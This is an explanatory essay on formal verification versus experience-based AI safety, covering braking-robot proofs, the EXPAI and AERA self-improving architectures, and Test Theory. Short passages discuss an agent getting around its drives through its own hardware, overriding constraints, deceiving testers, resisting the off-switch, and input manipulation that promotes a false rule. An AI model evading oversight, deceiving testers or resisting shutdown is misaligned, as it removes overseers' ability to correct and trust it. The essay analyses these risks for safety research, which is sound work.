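# Formal proof and learning from experience in AI safety: which parts of an agent can be verified

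## What do formal verification and experience-based AI safety mean?

Formal verification means producing a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a written specification. Chip designers use it routinely, and computer scientists have applied it to an operating-system kernel and to the steering of ground robots. It is attractive for AI safety because a proof covers every run of the model, including runs no tester would think to try.

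Experience-based AI (EXPAI) is another way to establish trust in a machine. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that an agent (a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them) should change itself in small, reversible steps, keep the changes that experience supports, and be taught and tested as it grows. They call this approach complementary to proof. On their account, some parts of such an agent may be verifiable, but its overall behaviour in the real world is not. A proof about a machine often establishes less than it appears to, so assessing this division requires knowing what such a proof does establish.

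### What goes into a proof

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. It answers yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, meaning a run of the system in which the property fails, and with some tools a yes comes with a proof. (They also count simulation-based searches for violations as formal verification. The narrower sense, a machine-checkable proof, is the one that matters here.)

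Suppose a robot drives in a straight line towards an obstacle. The model needs the robot's speed v, its distance d from the obstacle, and the controller's rule, which is to keep going until d falls to v²/(2b) and then brake as hard as possible, where b is the deceleration that the brakes deliver. A robot that slows at a steady rate b takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its braking distance is v²/(2b) metres.

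The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. For this robot, the specification can require that the gap be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving.

The proof also relies on environment assumptions, which are conditions it assumes about the world outside the system. Here, the assumptions are that the obstacle stands still, the sensors report speed and gap exactly, the brakes act immediately, and the floor has enough grip for a deceleration of b = 4 m/s².

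The last component is a checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel mentioned above, check their proof with a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, whose designers kept the code that everyone has to trust as small as they could. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* tells readers who doubt the proof that the assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the checker.

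With these in place, the robot's proof is short. It uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b). An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. The robot starts far enough away to satisfy the inequality and begins to brake when the two sides become equal. While it brakes, the gap and the braking distance both shrink at the rate v. The braking distance shrinks at this rate because it changes at v/b times the deceleration, which is b. The inequality therefore holds until the robot stops. Since v²/(2b) is positive whenever v is, the gap is positive whenever the robot is moving.

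At v = 4 m/s and b = 4 m/s², the robot needs 16/8 = 2 m to stop, and it brakes at 2 m. If the floor is wet and the tyres can manage only 2 m/s², the robot needs 16/4 = 4 m. It still brakes at 2 m, because its rule contains the old value of b, and it hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it shows only that the robot never runs into the obstacle if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², which they don't on the wet floor.

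A cautious engineer could assume b = 2 from the start and have the robot brake from 4 m everywhere, which would make it slower on dry floors. That assumption would still fail on ice with b = 0.5, where the same robot needs 16 m to stop.

Real verification work has the same shape with more terms in it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot driving along circular arcs avoids obstacles. In their model for stationary obstacles it may accelerate only if the gap exceeds

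v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the greatest acceleration and ε the longest time that can pass before the controller runs again. The extra term pays for the worst case in that interval. The robot may speed up for ε seconds, which covers Aε²/2 + εv metres, and it then needs A/b times that distance again because it has to brake from a higher speed. With A = 1 m/s² and a delay of a tenth of a second, the robot at 4 m/s needs about half a metre on top of its two.

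Mitsch and colleagues keep A, b and ε as symbols, so the theorem holds for every choice of values, but someone still has to find out what b is on the floor in question. The researchers say that verification shows the model has no bugs but cannot show whether it is realistic.

### Machine properties and world properties

On the wet floor, the controller correctly sent the brake command when the gap reached v²/(2·4), but the robot still ran into the obstacle. "The controller sends the brake command when the gap reaches v²/(2·4)" is a machine property, a statement about the agent's internal state or the commands it issues. "The robot never runs into the obstacle" is a world property, a statement about what happens outside the agent as a result of its commands.

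The distinction goes back to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which the developers build, from the environment, which they mostly take as it is. The two share a few events and states, but customers care about parts of the environment beyond these. For example, lift customers want the car to stop at the floor, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors.

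What connects the two is a set of facts about the equipment. In Jackson's example the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a car whose motor has just gone off rises another 8 inches. Switching off at the sensor signal therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch short, which is good enough. Jackson writes the general rule as E, S ⊢ R: from the environment assertions E and the machine's specification S, one can deduce the requirement R. If the car coasts for 12 inches instead of 8, S is still true and R no longer follows. (Jackson keeps the word "specification" for statements about the boundary between machine and environment. In the wider usage adopted here it can be about either side.)

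A 1993 accident shows by analogy how the gap can arise in practice, although nobody had offered a formal proof in that case. On 14 September, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers would work only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The aircraft touched down on its right leg, and the left leg followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later. The systems started to work only after that, when too little runway was left to stop, and two people died.

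The official report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) reproduces online, names the crew's decisions as the cause and adds that the design of the braking logic also affected what they could do. The logic worked as specified, but its test for "on the ground" did not suit an aircraft landing on one leg of its landing gear on a wet runway.

Machine properties also rest on assumptions, because a computer is a physical object. The seL4 developers have proved that the kernel's binary code implements its abstract specification, and that data cannot flow without permission, except through channels, such as timing, that their model leaves out. They assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct on one family of processors, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory would void the guarantee. But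 the list of assumptions is short, and people can review each item. Nobody can draw up such a list for every floor a robot may encounter, which is the main reason machine properties are easier to prove.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was the right one, given what people want and where they will use the system. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering guidance, describes verification as proving that "the product was done right" and validation as proving that "the right product was done". The chapter also discusses systems that pass one check and fail the other.

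Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verification theorem about an agent as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A verified agent can still go wrong in two ways. The assumption φ may be false, as in the wet floor example, or the requirement ψ may be a poor statement of what people wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The floor would stay dirty even though a proof that the robot maximises dirt collected would be correct.

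The braking robot's specification has a similar gap, because a robot that never moves satisfies it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved progress properties as well, which show that a safe robot can still reach its goal. They also found that they needed several definitions of "safe" once obstacles could move. The simplest requires only that the robot be stationary when a collision happens, so the robot may stop in the path of something that cannot brake in time. A stricter definition requires the robot to leave others room to stop.

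A theorem prover would not have shown that the weaker version was the wrong one to want. The seL4 project warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Russell and colleagues conclude that, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial", nobody can straightforwardly prove that satisfying ψ leads to a beneficial AI agent.

### Experience as a ground for trust

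Experience-based safety bases trust in an agent on how it has performed so far. Steunebrink and colleagues describe EXPAI agents, which improve themselves throughout their working lives by making small, tentative additions to their knowledge. An agent gives each addition little weight at first, rates it by how well its predictions turn out, and drops it if it does badly. Observed performance thus replaces advance proof that a change is beneficial. Meanwhile, people teach the agent, test it under pressure, and decide after each test whether to deploy it, teach it more, or scrap it. They come to trust it as they would an apprentice with a good record, but that record covers only situations that have already come up. David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Era of Experience" (2025) makes a different claim, about experience as a source of training data.

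### The 2016 passage and its three claims

The relation between the two approaches takes up only a few lines in Section 2 of the 2016 paper, where Steunebrink and colleagues set out its scope. The lines contain three separate claims:

1. The experience-based approach is complementary to proof-based approaches. What has to go is formal proof "as the only foundation".
2. Parts of an EXPAI implementation "may be amenable to formal verification".
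3. The behaviour of a practical AGI agent as a whole "cannot be captured formally", because no such agent in a complex environment can have the full set of axioms describing itself and that environment together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

These claims differ a good deal in strength. The claim that the approaches complement each other is a view about method, and few would dispute it. Verifying parts of an agent is raised only as a possibility, with no example of a part or a property that could be verified. Machine properties seem the natural candidates, but the passage leaves open which of them are worth proving.

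The claim that the whole agent cannot be verified has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no proof can guarantee what happens in the world without assuming something about the world. This is true, and it is equally true of lifts and braking robots. The strong reading is that no theorem with assumptions worth relying on could ever cover the whole agent. The wet-floor example does not establish this much stronger claim.

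The paper's introduction is harsher on proof than this passage. It gives three complaints:

- A proof relies on assumptions that will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete when the environment is as complex as the real world.
- Systems that rewrite themselves on the strength of proofs run into Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.
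- Finding beneficial self-modifications by way of proof takes either extraordinary foresight from the designers or a search too expensive to carry out.

The objection about assumptions is the same problem as in the wet floor example, and it applies to anyone who proves a property of the world. The other two objections apply only to an agent that has to prove its own rewrites are good before making them, not to an engineer who proves something from outside about a component that never changes.

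Because of the assumptions problem, the authors call such proofs "worthless (for the system's role in its environment)". The project summary on the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, describes proofs as "not proving much at all". It is hard to see how a worthless proof could complement anything, unless the words in brackets limit the verdict to properties of the world. Even then, the verdict seems too strong for the braking robot, because its proof identifies which number to measure before anyone uses the robot on a new floor.

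A footnote raises a concern about validation. A system might correctly prove that each change to itself serves the utility function (the numerical measure of success) its designers gave it, but that function might be flawed. EXPAI agents face the same risk because people write their top-level goals too. To address this, EXPAI requires that people can revise those goals while the agent is running, and that the agent cannot alter the routines that turn them into subgoals.

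## How does an experience-based agent change itself without proofs?

Every change that an EXPAI agent makes to itself goes through a trial period. In the workshop slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) proposes that each change should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. If a change passes the trial, the agent has what Steunebrink calls a backward-looking "proof" that it was an improvement. How safe this is depends on what the agent does with a change while the evidence is still coming in.

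### Granules, goals and the controller

The agent stores its knowledge as granules, small units that it can add and delete one at a time. Steunebrink and colleagues do not fix a format for granules, but they require that the agent can use each one forwards, to make a prediction, and backwards, to turn a goal into a subgoal. For example, a granule might predict that a robot that brakes fully from 4 m/s will stop after 2 m. If the robot's goal is to be at rest before an obstacle, the agent can use the same granule to derive the subgoal of starting to brake 2 m away from it. Control engineers call these two uses forward and inverse models. A subgoal from one granule must also be able to serve as the goal for another.

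Designers write a small initial set of granules, the seed, because an agent cannot build itself from nothing. They also set the drives, which are top-level goals that the agent cannot delete, and the constraints, which describe states it must avoid. An agent with constraints needs at least one drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, because otherwise it could avoid noticing a violation by not looking. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* acknowledges in a footnote that careful programming cannot stop an agent from getting around its drives by operating on its own hardware.

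The controller is the fixed procedure that combines granules and goals to produce actions. It runs granules backwards from the current goals to get subgoals, until it reaches a subgoal that is a command to a motor or other device. It executes that command at once. When subgoals compete, the controller compares their value, which comes from what people asked for, and their confidence, which comes from the record of the granules involved. The controller is a candidate for proof because it does not learn.

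Before committing to a subgoal, the agent has to simulate its effects and check them against its constraints and other commitments. This check can only find consequences that some granule predicts. If no granule connects wet floors with long braking distances, the simulation will wrongly predict that a robot on a wet floor stops in time.

### Adding, deleting and compressing

The agent usually adds granules when it is surprised, either because a prediction failed or because a goal succeeded unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for possible explanations and adds one or more of them as granules. It deletes granules when their ratings are poor or when it needs the memory.

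The agent also compresses what it knows, by replacing reliable granules with more general ones or by compiling them into faster machine code. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a technical report with the same title as the slides, gives an example of generalisation. A system observes that a yellow number 19 bus goes to Reykjavik University, and later that another with a different licence plate does too. It then forms the general rule that yellow number 19 buses go there, whatever their plates.

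An agent that learns only from surprises will miss causes it never happens to observe. EXPAI therefore includes curiosity. The agent makes up hypotheses, such as generalisations and analogies, stores them as low-confidence granules, and sets itself goals that would test them. The controller pursues these goals when they do not conflict with the ones people set, so in effect the agent runs experiments.

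### Why a new granule may only predict

At first the controller uses a new granule only forwards, to make predictions, because a wrong prediction wastes a little computing time, while a wrong subgoal can start a motor. The agent can compare the predictions with what happens and build up a record of their accuracy before any action depends on the granule.

Steunebrink and colleagues give no formula for confidence, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Let the confidence of a granule be

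successes/(trials + 8),

and let the controller use it for subgoals once this reaches 0.6. Suppose that the robot, braking from 4 m/s with plenty of room, slides for 4 m on a wet floor where it had predicted 2 m. It adds a granule that predicts 4 m whenever the floor is shiny. After 11 correct predictions in a row, the granule's confidence is 11/19, or about 0.58. After 12 it is 12/20 = 0.6, and from then on the granule can influence when the robot brakes. With one failure on its record, it would need 14 successes, because 13/22 is still below 0.6.

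This filter is good at removing granules that predict no better than a coin flip. A granule that is right half the time has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting its first 12 predictions right. The filter is less effective against granules that are nearly right, since one that is wrong a tenth of the time has a 28% chance of passing the same test. Some useless granules will also pass if enough are tested. Out of 10,000 that are right half the time, two or three would pass.

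Holding back new knowledge for a trial period is cautious only where the existing behaviour is safe, because the robot goes on acting in the meantime. Suppose the old granule, which predicts 2 m, has been right 100 times on dry floors, giving it a confidence of 100/108, or about 0.93. If the controller uses whichever granule has the higher confidence, the new one does not overtake the old until the 25th stop on a wet floor, and the robot brakes too late until then.

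Nivel and colleagues noticed this inertia in their system and reduced it. When the system decides whether to demote a piece of knowledge, it scales the record to a fixed number of trials, so a long history of success does less to prevent demotion. The system also learns the conditions under which each piece applies, so it could keep the old rule for dry floors.

A granule's record of good predictions is weaker evidence for using it backwards, to choose actions, than for using it to predict. A falling barometer predicts rain very well, but nobody can make it rain by pushing the needle down. Nivel and colleagues build new knowledge on the heuristic that "time precedence indicates causality", which would count the falling barometer as a cause of rain. The agent would discover the mistake only after it had acted on the granule and the rain had failed to come.

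### The argument that such an agent improves itself

Steunebrink and colleagues argue in eight steps that an EXPAI agent is capable of recursive self-improvement, by which they mean using what it currently knows to make increasingly better changes to itself:

1. The world has regularities that an agent can exploit, and it is not too deceptive or hostile, especially while a teacher protects the young agent. (This is the only assumption.)
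2. Granules are small and uniform, and together they determine everything the agent does.
3. The agent learns by adding, deleting and compressing granules.
4. Curiosity supplies it with goals of its own.
5. From 2 and 3, all learning is self-modification, and it can reach any part of the agent's behaviour.
6. From 1 and 4, the agent keeps gathering good experience.
7. From 5 and 6, the agent improves itself.
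8. Because it runs continuously and always applies its best current knowledge, it improves itself recursively.

The opening assumption plays the same role as an environment assumption in a proof, but it is less precise. An engineer can measure whether the brakes deliver 4 m/s², but it is unclear how anyone would measure whether a world is "not too deceptive". Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that in a sufficiently deceptive environment the changes their system makes would be useless. The changes could also be harmful, because someone who controls what the agent sees for 12 trials can bring a false granule up to the threshold in the example above.

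Step 7 relies on the unstated assumption that the agent's learning processes turn good experience into better granules. Without this, an agent could change and gather good experience but not get better. The assumption is plausible for prediction, since the agent deletes granules that predict badly. The argument does not address whether better prediction leads to behaviour that people want.

The agent improves "recursively" in step 8 in the sense that its knowledge guides what it does, and therefore what it experiences and learns next. But the routines that add, delete and compress stay as the designers wrote them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, distinguishes lasting improvement of a system from recursive self-improvement, which extends to the mechanisms of improvement. By that standard, the eight steps support lasting improvement but leave open whether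 the agent can improve itself recursively. Fixed learning routines are probably an advantage for safety, because people can inspect routines that stay the same.

The argument also doesn't show that the improvement continues without limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes recursive improvement from unbounded improvement, and concludes that with current architectures, open-ended improvement requires continued grounding from outside, in data, computing power or an environment. EXPAI meets part of this condition by design, since the agent keeps rating its granules against the world.

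### AERA, the prototype

Steunebrink and colleagues (2016) report no experiments of their own. They cite AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, as proof of concept. Nivel and colleagues had built it in a European project on robots that learn social skills by observation.

AERA's granules are "models", each of which links one pattern to another that follows it. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by the number of trials plus one. This is much more lenient than the illustrative formula. Two correct predictions in two trials give 2/3, so a threshold of 0.6 would admit the model after two trials instead of 12. If a model's reliability falls below a set level, it makes only silent predictions, which the system scores but regular models cannot use. It becomes a regular model again if its reliability recovers, and the system deletes it if its reliability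 falls below a second, lower level. AERA multiplies the reliabilities of models in a chain, so five models at 0.9 give a prediction with a likelihood of 0.59.

AERA's rule for committing to a subgoal is less reassuring. AERA commits if it predicts no harm to its other goals. If it predicts that another goal will fail, it keeps the goal with the higher expected value (urgency multiplied by likelihood). Since AERA represents constraints as a kind of drive, it seems that a more urgent goal could override a constraint. Nivel and colleagues also list lowering the priority of some drives as one way a system could cope with a shortage of computing power. A drive that the agent cannot delete may therefore still lose much of its influence.

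Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA agent called S1 on interviews. Two people talked in a virtual room, where each saw the other as an animated figure across a table with objects on it. S1 received their movements, the words a speech recogniser picked out, and the rhythm and pitch of their speech. After watching them, S1 took over one person's role.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres ("put it there"). The seed contained four commands (move hand, grab, release, point at), models of their effects, some categories of input, and a few goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". In the second experiment, the pair discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and an aluminium can. The vocabulary was 100 words, and S1 started with no grammar.

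| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Time S1 spent watching | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns it observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 could play both interviewer and interviewee. It learned that "it" refers to an object mentioned before, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. The most telling result was how S1 handled a time limit. It had seen the interviewer cut the other person short when time was running out. Later, when S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately dawdled over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. The mechanism worked as intended: S1 used its forward models to predict that it would miss the deadline and its inverse models to choose to interrupt.

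The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Two of the system's developers played the human parts in every session, and S1 was then tested with the same people it had watched. The researchers looked for errors by inspecting videos, with some tens of minutes for each role in the recycling experiment. Nobody was trying to mislead S1, and it had few constraints to violate apart from the time limit. S1 also had no curiosity and did not use AERA's facilities for controlling itself. The experiments therefore support the claim that an agent can learn a complicated task by adding and rating small models, but they provide little evidence about whether it would respect a constraint that conflicted with its goal. Nivel and colleagues say it was too early to judge whether the approach scales.

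AERA's developers have since moved on to other questions. The project's own list, OpenAERA's *Publications*, includes papers on cumulative learning (2018 and 2019), on transferring knowledge between tasks and on a platform for evaluating learners (both 2020), and on causal reasoning and agents that explain themselves (both 2023). In May 2026 the list had nothing newer than 2023, and none of the titles referred to an experiment on keeping to constraints under pressure. On an undated page of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson*, Thorisson still presents AERA as a system on the way to AGI that can learn autonomously, innovate and pursue new objectives.

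AERA has had some attention from outside the group. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review, describes its design and notes that the first version relied on learning by observation. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for a different AGI system, identifies the same loop of predicting, measuring the error and rewriting rules in AERA, but describes several of AERA's design choices as unnecessary.

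### Are small, low-confidence additions safe?

Steunebrink and colleagues hold that new granules are safe without prior proof because they are small, start with low confidence and capture patterns that the agent has really observed. They distinguish between epistemological integrity, which means that a change does not break useful knowledge and skills, and action integrity, which means that it does not lead to acts that violate people's constraints. Their three reasons concern only epistemological integrity. The reasons are fairly convincing for additions, because a new granule does not overwrite the old ones and the agent can remove it again.

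These reasons do not apply to deleting and compressing models. AERA has a routine that deletes the models it has used least recently. A robot running AERA that learned about ice in January could lose that knowledge by August, even if its model of ice had never made a mistake. Nivel and colleagues argue that removal is always permissible because bad results have shown the need for it, but this reason does not cover models deleted for lack of use.

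Compression can let a new rule skip the trial period. In the bus example, the general rule about yellow number 19 buses covers every licence plate in the city. It starts with a reliability of 2/3 before it has predicted anything, because the system credits it with the two cases used to make it.

Action integrity is even harder, because a rating reflects how many mistakes a granule makes, not how serious they are. Under the illustrative formula, a granule that is right 99 times in 100 has a confidence of 0.92, whether its one failure spilled a cup of water or injured someone.

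Granules with excellent ratings can also do harm in combination. Suppose the robot has learned that mopping makes a floor clean, and that braking 2 m before an obstacle is enough at 4 m/s. Both granules earned their ratings over long use, but the braking granule was used only on dry floors. The robot mops a corridor, then makes a delivery along it and hits an obstacle because the mopped floor is slippery. It lacked a third granule connecting mopping with braking, and the ratings of the other two did not show that this granule was missing.

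Rating every combination of granules is not practical. At 12 trials each, 1,000 granules need 12,000 trials, but their 499,500 pairs need about six million, and some accidents involve three or more granules. Multiplying the granules' reliabilities, as AERA does, doesn't help, because the danger lies in a situation that neither granule's record covers.

So the claim holds in one sense, because adding a small, low-confidence granule is unlikely to damage what the agent already knows. But this does not mean the agent will act safely once the granule has gained influence. Steunebrink and colleagues accept that the two kinds of integrity need different measures, and they turn to teaching and testing for action integrity.

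### Test Theory

Test Theory is a proposed method for gaining trust in a growing agent. Each test has five parts: a set of requirements that defines a task, the agent, some pressure, a stakeholder who judges the performance, and consequences. The consequences can affect the requirements as well as the agent, because people revise the requirements if the test shows they were wrong.

The stakeholder wants to find out how well the agent understands something. Steunebrink and colleagues count understanding as high if the agent can make and destroy the thing and use it in both common and new ways. In their example, an agent is shown a picture of an upside-down table and asked whether it is a table. An agent that answers only yes or no shows little understanding. It would show more by explaining that someone could turn the table over and put things on it, and more again by climbing on a table,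 unprompted, to reach something high up.

Pressure means making the agent do its task close to the point of violating a constraint. The constraints should include both those specific to the test and permanent ones, such as not harming people, so that testers can see which the agent violates first. Testers should begin where failure would do little harm.

A task from the same conference shows how a tester could adjust the pressure on an agent. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a vehicle that must travel 8 m over a frictionless surface in under 5 seconds on less than 10 joules of energy. If the vehicle's mass is 2 kg, an agent that keeps the power steady needs about 5.8 joules, well within the budget. If the tester cuts the budget to 3 joules, steady power no longer works, but the agent can still succeed by using nearly all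 the energy in the first 0.3 seconds and then coasting. Below about 2.7 joules, the task is impossible at the vehicle's maximum power of 10 watts, and the best an agent can do is report that it expects to fail.

Such a series of tests shows how performance falls as conditions get worse. If it falls gradually, the agent degrades gracefully, and an observer can anticipate failure. A brittle agent fails suddenly under modest interference. A robust agent may perform well for a long time and then also fail suddenly, which is dangerous because its behaviour gives no warning. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore want the agent to report its confidence that it can keep meeting the requirements, and ideally this confidence declines gradually even though performance does not.

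A good test for the mopping robot would combine a recently mopped corridor with a tight delivery time, but somebody has to think of that combination, or the teaching has to be broad enough to include it by luck. Confidence reports have a similar weakness if the agent derives them from its granules' ratings, since both of the robot's granules had high ratings just before the accident. How much testing can establish about safety in general is an empirical question with its own literature.

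In 2016, Test Theory was still a plan, and Steunebrink and colleagues were working out which kinds of task reveal which level of understanding. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, describes work on a curriculum that would specify what to teach an agent, in what order, and when to reteach it. In the profile, Steunebrink says that "a lot of work remains" on the teaching and testing methods. The approach also requires people to spend a great deal of time with each agent, unlike the more popular ways of improving AI.

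The teaching also has a time limit. Steunebrink argues in the slides that people cannot directly control an agent much more powerful than themselves, so its values have to settle into stable constraints before it can stop anyone from pressing the off-switch, by force or persuasion. Steunebrink calls this moment the "deadline of control". The 2016 paper recommends regular testing before the agent becomes capable of deception, because after that it could pass the tests by deceiving its testers. Neither work explains how the testers would know that this point was near.

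## Why can the agent's whole behaviour in the world not be captured formally?

The argument in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* is about what a formal description would have to contain. With its unstated step written out, it runs as follows:

1. What an agent does in the world depends on the agent and its environment together.
2. To capture that behaviour formally, someone needs axioms (the statements a proof starts from) that describe the agent and the environment as a pair.
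3. Nobody has the full set of these axioms for a practical AGI agent in a complex environment.
4. So nobody can capture the agent's whole behaviour formally.

Premise 1 is true, as the wet floor showed. In Kumar's profile, Steunebrink gives two reasons for premise 3: people cannot describe the environment in all its complexity, and they cannot foresee which environments the agent will end up in. Steunebrink adds that the agent will lack the energy, time and information to act optimally. This limitation matters only for proofs of optimality, since a robot can stop in time without stopping in the best possible way.

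### Why nobody has the full axioms

The agent's half of the pair is harder to describe than it looks, because the agent learns. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, point out that a general agent has to cope with environments its designers did not foresee. It must therefore adapt, and its response to a new situation will depend mostly on how experience has shaped its knowledge and motivations. Two robots might leave the factory with identical code, but if one learns on carpet and the other on tiles, they may brake differently a year later. Bieger and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such a system's behaviour over the medium or long term, even with the full source code, and that no mathematical guarantee of its safety is possible. (Thórisson also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so this isn't independent support.)

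Minai (2025) extends the point from skills to values in *Bounded Alignment*, arguing that an agent's values emerge from its dealings with a changing world and may shift as it learns. On this account, the most people can expect is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) explains why the world is so hard to capture formally. A developer can write rules about an agent's commands, but people care about the consequences. To find out which commands have acceptable consequences, the developer has to work backwards from outcomes, which requires a model of the world. Our best models, those of physics and chemistry, are incomplete. Even where scientists know the equations, chaos limits prediction, as it does for three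 bodies that attract each other by gravity. For an agent that deals with people, the developer would also need models of psychology and society, which are far less successful than those of physics.

According to Jilk, the difficulty begins at the boundary between machine properties and world properties, where sensor signals become data and where data become movement. Proofs about what happens inside that boundary require no physics, as long as the hardware works.

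Writing down the requirement is difficult too. Jilk considers an agent with the rule "never kill a human" and supposes that it can recognise humans perfectly. Someone still has to define killing. A list of methods, weapons and poisons will never be complete, and an agent that gains by a death will find a method that isn't on the list. Forbidding the agent to "cause" a death would still require someone to define "cause".

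Seshia and colleagues point out that engineers may not know enough about an agent's environment to write axioms for it. When engineers verify a device driver, they know exactly how the driver and its surroundings interact. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone say how they behave. Engineers usually deal with such gaps by over-approximating, which means letting the modelled environment do everything the real one can do and more. A proof that holds in this model also holds in the real environment. But if every other car in the model may swerve at any moment, the verifier will find a crash for almost any design. Seshia and colleagues expect so many false alarms of this kind that verifying against such a model becomes useless in practice.

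### What follows from the missing axioms

Premise 3 therefore looks secure. The weak point is premise 2, because "capture" is ambiguous. If it means predicting everything the agent will do, full axioms are necessary and the argument succeeds. But the argument fails if "capture" means proving something important about the agent's behaviour, because such a proof seldom needs a full description. Engineers, for example, can work out what load a bridge will carry without having full axioms for the bridge, the river under it and the traffic on it.

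Bieger and colleagues move from one meaning to the other when they infer that no guarantee is possible because a learning agent is unpredictable. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, makes a similar move when he says that if a system can have truly unexpected behaviour, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe" (quoted in Yampolskiy, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, 2016). This is right if the behaviour can be unexpected in every respect. But programmers can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move, even if every move it makes surprises them.

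The braking robot shows how a proof can do without the missing axioms. Suppose the robot now chooses its own routes and speeds using what it has learned, which depends on where it has been. Its last step before sending any command is still a fixed check. If the reported gap is no larger than the braking distance for the reported speed, it sends the brake command.

A proof can show that the controller sends the brake command whenever the reported gap is that small. If the sensors can report 1,000 different gaps and 500 different speeds, there are 500,000 possible readings and about 10⁵⁷ possible sequences of ten readings, too many for anyone to test. But the comparison gives the right command for any reading, whatever the rest of the program has computed or stored, so a proof for a single step covers sequences of any length.

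The proof also holds whatever the robot has experienced, because experience can affect the program only through its inputs and what it stores, and the proof covers every possible value of both. Bieger and colleagues are right that the source code does not determine what the robot will do next, but it does determine that the robot will send this command in this situation. A further machine property to prove is that the learning routines cannot alter or bypass the comparison.

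Jilk accepts that such proofs are possible. The undecidability theorem in the same paper concerns a general automatic procedure for checking agents, and Jilk says that it does not rule out a manual proof about a particular agent. For example, an agent that never outputs anything conforms to any rule against doing harm. Jilk objects that manual proofs take too much work, because developers would have to redo them after every change to the code and, for a learning agent, allow for every possible history of inputs. The robot's proof covers every such history with little work, but only because the property concerns a single fixed step.

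World properties are harder to prove, but here too a proof can cover a class of environments without fully describing any of them. Let b be the deceleration that the robot's rule assumes, and let the real deceleration a vary but never fall below b. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v, and the required distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate va/b, which is at least v. So the gap never becomes smaller than the required distance, and the robot stops in time. The theorem holds on carpet, on tiles and on a floor that changes halfway through the stop.

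The class can even include people. Suppose that anything in the robot's path may move towards it at up to u metres per second. The gap now shrinks at a rate of at most v + u, and the robot needs a distance of

v²/(2b) + uv/b.

While the robot brakes, this distance shrinks at a rate of (v + u)a/b, which is at least v + u, so the same argument holds. If v is 4 m/s and b is 4 m/s², as before, and people walk at up to 1 m/s, the robot has to start braking at 3 m instead of 2 m so that it is standing still if anyone touches it.

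Jilk is right that predicting people takes psychology. This proof avoids psychology by assuming only a limit on people's speed, and nothing about what they want or intend. The property it proves is modest, though, because someone could still walk into the stationary robot and fall over it.

The more environments the proof covers, the less the robot can do. To allow for someone running at 10 m/s, the robot would also have to brake at 12 m. In a building where it can see only 3 m ahead, it would have to slow to about 1.1 m/s. This is a small example of the over-approximation problem described by Seshia and colleagues. If the class of environments is wide enough, only a robot that never moves will satisfy the specification.

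An unlisted variable need not invalidate the proof, but it can weaken the evidence for the proof's assumptions. The assumption that the robot slows by at least 4 m/s² covers everything that affects braking, including causes nobody has thought of. A downward slope of 10% takes almost 1 m/s² off the braking. An engineer who forgot about ramps would still have a correct proof, but might test the brakes only on level floors and wrongly conclude that the assumption holds throughout the building.

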